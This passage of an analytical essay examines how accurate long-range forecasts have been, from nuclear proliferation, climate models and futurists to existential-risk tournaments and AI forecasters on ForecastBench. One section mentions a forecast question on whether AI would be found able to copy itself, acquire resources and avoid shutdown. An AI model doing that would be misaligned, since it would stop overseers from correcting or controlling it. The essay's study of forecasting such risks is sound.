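A 20% risk over five years therefore becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. This formula doesn't apply if the risk rises or falls over time. Participants who started at 10% or more mostly raised their later estimates by less than the formula implies, and the nuclear specialists came closest to it. Averaging many people's forecasts reduced such errors, especially at 25 years, and the average was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts.

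This is probably the best evidence that some people can forecast some political events 25 years ahead, but it is thin. The statistical test of the specialists' advantage treats 42 nuclear questions at three horizons as 126 separate observations, but the horizons overlap, and Pakistan and North Korea appear in both the 1988 and the 1997 questions. The evidence that specialists can spot changes comes from only three countries, and two of those changes were linked, since Pakistan's nuclear tests followed directly on India's.

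The specialists may have been lucky as well. In 1997 they put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the generalists put it at 13%. No nuclear weapons were used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 across their 10- and 25-year forecasts against the generalists' 0.73.

The researchers also picked topics that forecasters had a chance of predicting. They looked for things that change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. They left out countries like Iceland as too easy, and rejected the question of who would be president in 25 years as hopeless. They concede that any long-range skill they found may come from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

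### A hundred inventions by 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It listed a hundred technical advances that they considered "very likely" to arrive by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from various scientific fields to grade the whole list on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (best) to "What?" (worst). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better.

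About 45% of the forecasts passed. The four best-rated included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts directly to homes. The four worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, which is ambiguous. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) infers their confidence from the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which corresponds to probabilities between 17% and 83%. The hundred "very likely" innovations should therefore all have probabilities above 83%.

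On this reading, they were very overconfident. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of 100 events, 45 of which happen, gets a Brier score of 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Saying 50% every time would have scored a better 0.25. Certainty that none of the events would happen would also have scored 0.45.

This comparison shows that the confidence was misplaced, but not whether the list was good. Of the hundred innovations listed, 45 arrived within 33 years. Whether that is impressive depends on how obvious the innovations were in 1967, and nobody polled other experts at the time.

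Extrapolating past progress would also have been unreliable. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) argues that anyone in 1966 who had projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of life would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. A forecaster can also predict an invention correctly but be wrong about its use. Kay points out that automated grocery shops, for example, were technically feasible by 1998 but people didn't want them.

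### Population and temperature

Forecasters have done better with some large, slow-moving totals. Muehlhauser quotes a 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was roughly 4% too high. He chose it as an example of precise wording, so he probably didn't pick it for its accuracy.

The forecast was much more accurate than assuming no change, which would have been off by two billion, but it did not beat every simple method. The world was adding about 75 million people a year in the early 1970s, and continuing at that pace gives 6.0 billion, slightly closer than the forecast. Continuing at the same percentage rate, just under 2% a year, gives about 6.6 billion, clearly worse. A demographer had good reason to expect something between these two, because everyone who would be over 25 in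 2000 was already alive in 1975, and the main uncertainty was how many children people would have.

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book based on a computer model of the world economy, described a "standard run" in which population and industry keep growing past 2000 and then collapse during the 21st century as resources run short. Later data that match the growth don't by themselves support the collapse, since anyone who extrapolated the trends of 1972 would also have predicted growth. Whether the model predicts better than extrapolation can only be tested around the turning point from growth to collapse, and much of the period in which that could come is still ahead.

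Researchers have tested climate models far more thoroughly. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001 with later observations, up to 2017 at the latest. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 passed, four showed too much warming, and three showed too little.

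They also calculated a skill score, where 1 is a perfect projection and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69, so the typical error in the rate of warming was a little under a third of the error from assuming no warming.

A climate projection combines a forecast of what people will emit with a forecast of how the planet will respond. Emissions largely determine the "forcing", which is the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences, and physics determines how much the planet warms for a given forcing. Hausfather and colleagues compared how much warming 17 models produced for a given forcing with observations, and found that 14 were consistent.

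The best-known example is the projection of global warming that the NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues published in 1988. The scenario they considered most plausible showed about 54% more warming than occurred, mostly because it overestimated future forcing (the change in the Earth's energy balance that drives warming). The overestimate came particularly from methane and halocarbons (industrial gases, many of which governments phased out to protect the ozone layer). Given the actual forcing, the model was consistent with observations, so the main error was in predicting what people would do.

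Other projections were right partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere warms at once, ignoring the time it takes to heat the oceans, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled out, so a grader who looked only at the temperatures would have given these models full marks. Correcting for forcing lowers some of their scores, which is why the average skill score stays at 0.69 even though more models pass.

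Forecasts of carbon dioxide were less accurate than the physics but still useful. A 1972 forecast, also in Muehlhauser's collection, put the concentration in 2000 at 380 parts per million. The actual concentration was about 370, up from 327 in 1972. Extending the rise of about one part per million a year would have given 355, which is further off. Most of the old climate projections that Hausfather and colleagues examined also overestimated carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million.

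Climate models look less impressive over shorter periods when the baseline is stronger than "no change". Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, compared a model from Britain's Hadley Centre with standard statistical methods that extrapolate from past data. The simple methods were at least as accurate for global temperature 10 to 20 years ahead. But extrapolation can only continue a trend that already appears in the data. In the early 1970s people thought that the world had been cooling for several decades, and only a model of the mechanism gave a reason to expect the warming that followed.

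### The same futurists, graded kindly and harshly

The grading of the forecasts discussed so far has been fairly uncontroversial. Forecasts that are sentences in books and interviews are much harder to grade, and two people who graded futurists in 2022 came to opposite conclusions.

Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about technology decades ahead. He was co-head of Open Philanthropy and had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, so he had a stake in the answer. He commissioned a firm called Arb Research to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories and not for having been right, and Arb used only their nonfiction. The results for predictions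 30 or more years ahead were:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct, leaving out the ambiguous and near misses | Share correct, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky concludes that Asimov's record was impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. Arb also rated how far each prediction departed from what people expected at the time. Of the predictions rated difficult, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17. These ratings are a sensible attempt to make up for the missing baseline, but the raters already knew what had happened, which can make a correct prediction seem more obvious than it was.

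The programmer Dan Luu graded predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Of the three who had made enough precise predictions to score, Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%.

Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up. Luu would count near misses as misses and exclude only the truly ambiguous cases, which would put the scores somewhere between the last two columns of the table. That lowers them by at most ten percentage points, so it can't explain most of the gap between Asimov and Kurzweil. Whether vague predictions count may matter more. Arb marked as "unambiguously right" a passage in which the writer only asks whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Luu wouldn't have counted this as a prediction, nor claims that something "may well" happen or that a current trend will become somewhat more important.

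Arb was also sometimes too harsh. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay objected that Arb had marked this as incorrect, although people reached orbit 12 years later and the Moon 20 years later.

Luu and Karnofsky mostly graded different forecasters, so some of their disagreement may reflect differences in the forecasters' skill. Both, however, discuss Kurzweil's record. An article by one of Kurzweil's business partners puts his accuracy at 86%, counting predictions that were off by a year or two as "essentially correct". Luu checked the Wikipedia list that the article cites and found 4 of 59 predictions correct (7%), or 7 of 62 (11%) with more generous rules about which predictions to include.

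Karnofsky and Luu also interpret the same set of ratings differently. Volunteers had graded 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 for "true" to 5 for "false". Karnofsky counts "true" and "weakly true" together and finds that the false ratings outnumber them by almost three to one, so roughly a quarter of the clear verdicts were favourable. Luu averages the ratings for each prediction and finds that only three of the 105, or 3%, round to "true".

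Luu is right that adding up all the ratings is a mistake, because the volunteers skipped many predictions, so predictions with more ratings count for more. But his own method is strict. If three people rate a prediction "true" and a fourth rates it "false", the average is 2, and Luu doesn't count it as true.

How strictly forecasts are graded should depend on how they will be used. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. A finance minister who raises the pension age because of that forecast needs the date to be right. An investor who wants to know which industries will grow over the next half-century can tolerate an error of ten years. But no reasonable standard would raise a score from 7% to 86%.

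Karnofsky distinguishes overconfidence from lack of insight. He says people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right and look foolish only because they were so sure of them. If that is true, a reader could do fairly well by taking futurists' ideas and ignoring their confidence. But a hit rate is a poor measure of insight if it mixes bold predictions with safe ones. Luu found that Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly dull, such as the prediction that no giant economic collapse would stop growth.

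### What has proved predictable, and which forecasts survive

Forecasts of totals that change slowly have the best record. Population is predictable over a few decades because most of the people who will be alive then have already been born. Global temperature is predictable for a given path of emissions, but the emissions are harder to predict. People who know the subject seem partly able to predict 25 years ahead whether a country will acquire nuclear weapons, while forecasts about borders that far ahead are hardly better than the base rate.

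Forecasts about faster-moving politics have done worse. In the main part of Tetlock's project, experts had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators even one to five years ahead. For technology, forecasters seem to be better at predicting what is possible than when it will arrive or how it will affect society. *Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post, reaches the same conclusion, but it relies on its author's impressions rather than a count of forecasts.

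The question about respiratory infections is among the harder kinds to forecast because it depends on someone inventing a product and on people then using it. Forecasters have usually expected too much too soon on such questions, which gives some support to the low probabilities from FutureSearch and the others. But those past forecasts came mostly from enthusiasts, in decades when AI did little of the research.

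All these comparisons also depend on which forecasts survived to be graded. People remember the striking successes, and forecasters encourage them to. Luu points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right still has 20 successes to show. Critics pick out failures instead, and like to quote the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the period to "1970s and 1980s".

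Forecasters who choose their own questions can make their record look better than it should, just as they can by counting only their successes. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his resolved public bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. For example, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won because Britain didn't leave until 31 January of that year. His record shows good judgement about which bets to accept, but it can't be compared with the record of someone who must answer whatever a government asks.

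Albright, Karnofsky and Luu all guarded against this to some extent. Albright's panel graded every item on a published list, and Karnofsky and Luu chose their main groups of forecasters before looking at the results. (Luu picked his examples of good forecasters, including Caplan, from memory, and says that this could bias the comparison.) But all three could only use predictions that somebody had published and kept. Publishers and broadcasters tend to prefer bold predictions, so the surviving record probably makes forecasters look worse than they were. For example, Wikipedia's list of futurists is unlikely to include a civil servant who correctly predicted in 1970 that a pension scheme would cost about what the trend implied.

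## Whether accuracy over a few years says anything about accuracy over decades

Researchers have graded few long-range forecasts well, so people who trust a forecaster about 2040 usually rely on a much shorter record. Superforecasters earned the title over a year or two, on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. The reputation of AI systems rests mostly on questions that resolve within months. Whether to believe either group's forecasts of respiratory infections in 2040 depends partly on whether short-term skill carries over to decades.

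Accuracy over a few years is probably some evidence of accuracy over decades, because starting from a base rate and admitting uncertainty should help at any horizon. But the forecaster Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives reasons to expect other forecasting skills to carry over less well. People who forecast elections can correct their mistakes every few months, whereas nobody gets many rounds of practice on 20-year questions. Also, "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule over six months but may be a bad one over 20 years.

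Short records also favour people who ignore rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance that ten years pass without one is 0.98^10, or about 82%. If none happens, a forecaster who said 0% every year scores better over the decade than one who correctly said 2%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to run, studied this question through a tournament about threats to humanity, held from June to October 2022. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that it had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. There were 172 questions. Everyone estimated the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each person also got a random selection of shorter-range questions.

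Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the procedure in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants began by forecasting alone. They then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw what the other teams had concluded. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words. The organisers paid cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. They couldn't pay for accuracy about 2100, so for dates after 2030 they rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say.

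The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In relative terms they were further apart on extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors:

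| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | Experts on the subject (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Asteroids and other causes outside human control | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts weren't simply gloomier about everything. Both groups gave almost the same number for asteroids and the like, where the distant past provides a base rate. They disagreed about dangers that have no such record. (The experts' 1% for engineered pathogens comes from only seven people.)

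Four months of argument hardly moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if people had been patiently weighing the evidence, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed and no outcome was due that could embarrass them. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten most of the question by then. Half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

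Estimates of probabilities this small also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect on superforecasters and experts, but nobody had tested this.

Still, people use these forecasts. For *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy needed the probability of a biological catastrophe to work out whether faster science does more good than harm. He treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for such estimates but stresses that its forecasts may be wrong. His results depended heavily on whether he used the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'.

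### How the first 38 questions turned out

One way to choose between the groups is to compare their accuracy on the questions that resolved first. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, including some on AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores.

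The two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored at about the level of the tournament's 3rd percentile.

But individual participants did not beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so both rules were hard to beat over two or three years. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat predicting no change, and no evidence that they beat extending the trend.

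Social scientists have done no better on questions about society itself. *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (Grossmann et al., 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments, with 86 and 120 teams. The teams received past data on measures such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, and predicted each month's values for up to a year ahead. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as repeating the historical mean, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had studied the subject, based their forecasts on past data and used simpler models.

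Forecasters who lose to a simple rule over one to three years may still beat it over 25. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, the nuclear specialists only tied with a forecast of "no change" after five years, but had less than half its error after 25. Little changes in a short period, so knowing what is likely to change eventually gives almost no advantage. A short test can therefore fail to detect the knowledge forecasters need to answer long-horizon questions.

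### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute also found that the participants who did best on the 38 questions did not differ from the others in their views about 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

A test like this could easily miss a real connection. Among 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck in the accuracy scores makes a real correlation look smaller still. If a share s of the variation in scores comes from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of r will appear on average as

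r × √s.

If half the variation was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, and the test would miss it more often than not. Luck may well have accounted for more than half. Participants could skip some short-range questions, and several questions were closely related, so anyone who expected fast progress in AI got that whole group right.

The participants may also have been too similar in skill to show whether skill was linked to either view. Height matters a lot in basketball, but it explains less of the difference between professional players, who are nearly all tall. The organisers chose the superforecasters for their accuracy and the experts for their knowledge, so skill varied little among them.

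A larger sample wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the institute compared people's short-range accuracy with their opinions about 2100, not with how accurate those opinions are. Even if skill carried over perfectly, the correlation could be zero, because skilled forecasters would cluster around the right answer while less skilled ones might overestimate the risk as often as they underestimate it. And a strong correlation might only mean that good short-range forecasters tend to share a mistake.

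In the tournament, groups with nearly the same short-range accuracy gave estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 that differed by a factor of eight. So a good record over three years, at least at this level of accuracy, does little to narrow the long-range answer. Looking only at the best forecasters doesn't obviously help. Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, a team with an outstanding record on short-range questions, says the team expects more dramatic change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did.

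Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. Both groups might therefore have been less worried if the organisers had recruited more widely.

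Participants were also rewarded for predicting other participants' answers. Skill at this is another possible guide to whose forecasts to trust, and the people who did it well gave lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, points out that the superforecasters led in this exercise because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so their lead may reflect familiarity more than insight.

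### When good forecasters underestimated AI

The resolved questions that surprised the forecasters most were about AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

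The underestimates continued after the tournament. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with what various people had expected. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI researchers did better but were also too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

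The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions with million-dollar prizes, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Just that summer, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at 5%, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

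Todd made similar mistakes. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is sensible in most fields, because unusual spurts tend to fade, but here the new trend continued.

Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a problem. Well-calibrated forecasters should see one in twenty of their 5% events happen, and critics tend to notice the unlikely events that happened and forget those that didn't. The outcomes of the tournament's four AI questions also weren't independent, since one unexpectedly fast period of progress could explain all four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening.

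A fairer test is whether people's middle estimates turn out too low about as often as too high. Estimates of AI capabilities have mostly been too low, and Alexander says this has happened every year. This looks like a real bias, although the errors may come from only one or two independent surprises. It also seems to be limited to AI capabilities. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have much effect on GDP or employment. In the tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

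One missed trend can matter a great deal over decades, because many other forecasts assume it won't happen. FutureSearch, for example, assumes that AI won't transform drug development before 2040. The missed forecasts about AI are a good reason to examine that assumption, but they don't show that the 7% for respiratory infections is too low, since clinical trials and mass adoption would still take time.

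Agreeing on the speed of AI progress would not have settled the dispute about extinction either. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour. The median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts.

### Looking for early signs

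In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, which events in the near future would change their minds. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the other side's arguments.

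The main task was to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and move people's estimates for 2100 as much as possible. The institute measured this by asking for conditional forecasts. Take somebody who puts the risk at 25% and considers an event that has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, this person's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal the present estimate:

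0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A person's forecasts are inconsistent if their conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability they give each condition, don't average to their current forecast. So someone who might change their mind a lot in one direction but only a little in the other must think the large change is less likely.

The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put the chance of this at about 1%. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, the worried group would become less worried. By the participants' own forecasts, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

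The actual change could be larger, because that figure is an average that weights each outcome by how likely each side thinks it is. A finding that would multiply the sceptics' estimate by ten adds little to the average, because they consider it almost impossible. Several near-term questions together might also move people more than any one of them. But the institute had no estimate of how the questions were related, and the ones that mattered most to one side were mostly different from those that mattered to the other.

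The two sides were closer on some long-range questions than on the risk by 2100. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of a broader set of disasters caused by AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. They disagreed largely about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

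These dates reflected different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Events before 2030 may show that AI is improving faster or slower than expected, but they can hardly establish which comparison is better for the rest of the century. Karger calls it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to reveal who was right.

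The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. The institute can then check whether the people who were most accurate over two or three years were also most accurate over eight.

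## How AI forecasters perform on questions that resolve within months

AI systems have a large track record on questions that resolve within weeks or months, but none yet on questions that take decades to resolve. In 2024 the best language models forecast only about as well as the median of a group of ordinary people. By the summer of 2026 the best AI systems were roughly as good as the best humans, though people still disagree about how close they were.

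### From a question to a probability

A language model can state a probability at once from what it learned in training. That isn't much use when the answer depends on last week's news, so companies build programs that make the model do research first. One of the most accurate belongs to the company Cassi AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, outlines how it works:

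1. The program breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries. If the question is whether US health authorities will report 10,000 human cases of bird flu by the end of the year, it might ask how many cases there have been so far and how fast the number is growing.
2. It retrieves up-to-date information and discards whatever is irrelevant or too old.
3. Several language models each estimate the probability.
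4. Another language model analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

The last step, combining the forecasts, can do better than simple averaging if it takes into account the reasons behind them. Suppose four models answer 2%, 3%, 3% and 40%, which gives an average of 12% and a median of 3%. Only the reasons can show whether the fourth model made a mistake or found something the others missed. If it counted infected birds as human cases, 3% is about right. If it found an alarming report from that morning, the answer should be much closer to 40%.

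*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a system in which a "supervisor" reconciles conflicting forecasts and a statistical correction then adjusts for the models' biases. If a system's past forecasts have been too cautious, for example, such a correction can square the odds, so a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 94% (16 to 1). Cassi leaves out the statistical correction because it finds that current models are already well calibrated, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

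The main advantage of these systems is how much research they can do. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, estimates that an AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, the company whose system gave respiratory infections an 8.8% chance of halving. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. But AI forecasters can't open some web pages, and they sometimes misapply probability or are too confident in their own reasoning.

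A year earlier, de Neufville had thought that AI couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He still thinks its judgement is generally worse than people's, but he now believes judgement matters less than he used to think, because human forecasters often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do. That seems plausible when the relevant facts are online.

### How ForecastBench compares people and machines

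The best-known comparison with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that Karger and colleagues set up in 2024. Its questions cover only events that haven't happened yet, so no model's training data can contain the answers. Every two weeks it releases 500 new questions, half of them "dataset" questions and half "market" questions.

A program generates the dataset questions from public statistics. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives examples from September 2025, such as whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the 30 days before 27 December, and whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain swimming record a month later. The market questions come from Metaculus and three other sites where people bet on or forecast events. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at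 least 100 military casualties by the end of September.

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters each answered at least 20 questions from a set of 200. Each question received eight answers on average, and the median answers had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better). The general public's median answers scored 0.121, and the best language model scored 0.122, although it could see the market's forecast on market questions.

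The superforecasters haven't taken part since, so newer systems have never answered the same questions as they did. To compare the two, the researchers estimate how difficult each question was. For dataset questions, they treat each score as the sum of the question's difficulty, the forecaster's typical error and chance. Suppose an old model scored 0.03 worse than the superforecasters on the 2024 questions, and a new model later beat the old one by 0.03 on the 2026 questions. The new model then counts as equal to the superforecasters. When the comparison runs through several models, the errors from each step add up. For market questions, the researchers use the market's squared error as the difficulty, so a forecaster gets credit only for being more accurate than the market.

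### The result of July 2026

In October 2025 the superforecasters were ahead, with a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026 their lead over several systems was too small to distinguish from chance. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated a p-value for each system, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

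The results on each type of question suggest that AI systems have caught up with superforecasters, although failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. On market questions, Cassi became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters. On dataset questions, 17 systems ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute concludes that the results are more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead.

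This happened sooner than most people had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains that the institute had extended past trends to predict parity in November 2026, and later moved the date to March or May 2027. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI hasn't clearly beaten the superforecasters yet, but it is much closer than those dates suggested.

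### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. In its essay *Not So Fast*, it objects that the superforecasters stopped taking part in ForecastBench two years ago, and that they worked "largely alone" when they did take part, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts.

About halfway through the superforecasters' nine days, Karger and colleagues let them see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question, so the complaint that they worked alone is only partly right. But they couldn't update their forecasts in the following weeks as news came in. People probably haven't become much better at forecasting in two years, except by using AI, so the age of the human forecasts isn't unfair in itself. The more serious problem is the chain of comparisons that links 2024 to 2026, which the institute warns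 becomes less reliable over time. Having a new group of superforecasters answer the same questions as the current systems would solve this. The institute announced such a round for autumn 2026 but had not published any results by early December.

Another objection is that the comparison favours the humans. A commenter on a forum copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) pointed out that the paper compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. This was a good point about GPT-4.5, but it is less relevant to Cassi's system, which already combines the forecasts of several models. Still, a system that matches the median is more accurate than a typical superforecaster.

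Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters also expected one of the many AI entries to beat them by luck. Luck may well explain which system came top, but it is less likely to explain why systems from several companies reached almost the same level at about the same time.

Good Judgment's strongest objection may be that its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, whereas ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. If Good Judgment is right, then even if AI matches superforecasters on ForecastBench, it may not match them on the questions that governments pay for. Good Judgment says that AI hasn't matched its superforecasters in its client work, but admits that the sample is small.

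### How much comes from the market price

Forecasters on the main ForecastBench leaderboard can see the market's forecast, or price, for each market question, so they can score well without any skill by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 did almost exactly this, as its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment asks whether the systems that reached parity are doing the same.

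Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, works out how well a pure copier would do. ForecastBench now reports a "Brier Index", which is 100 × (1 − √B) for a Brier score of B, so that always answering 50% gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100. These were the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Ordinary language models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
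| Ordinary language models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

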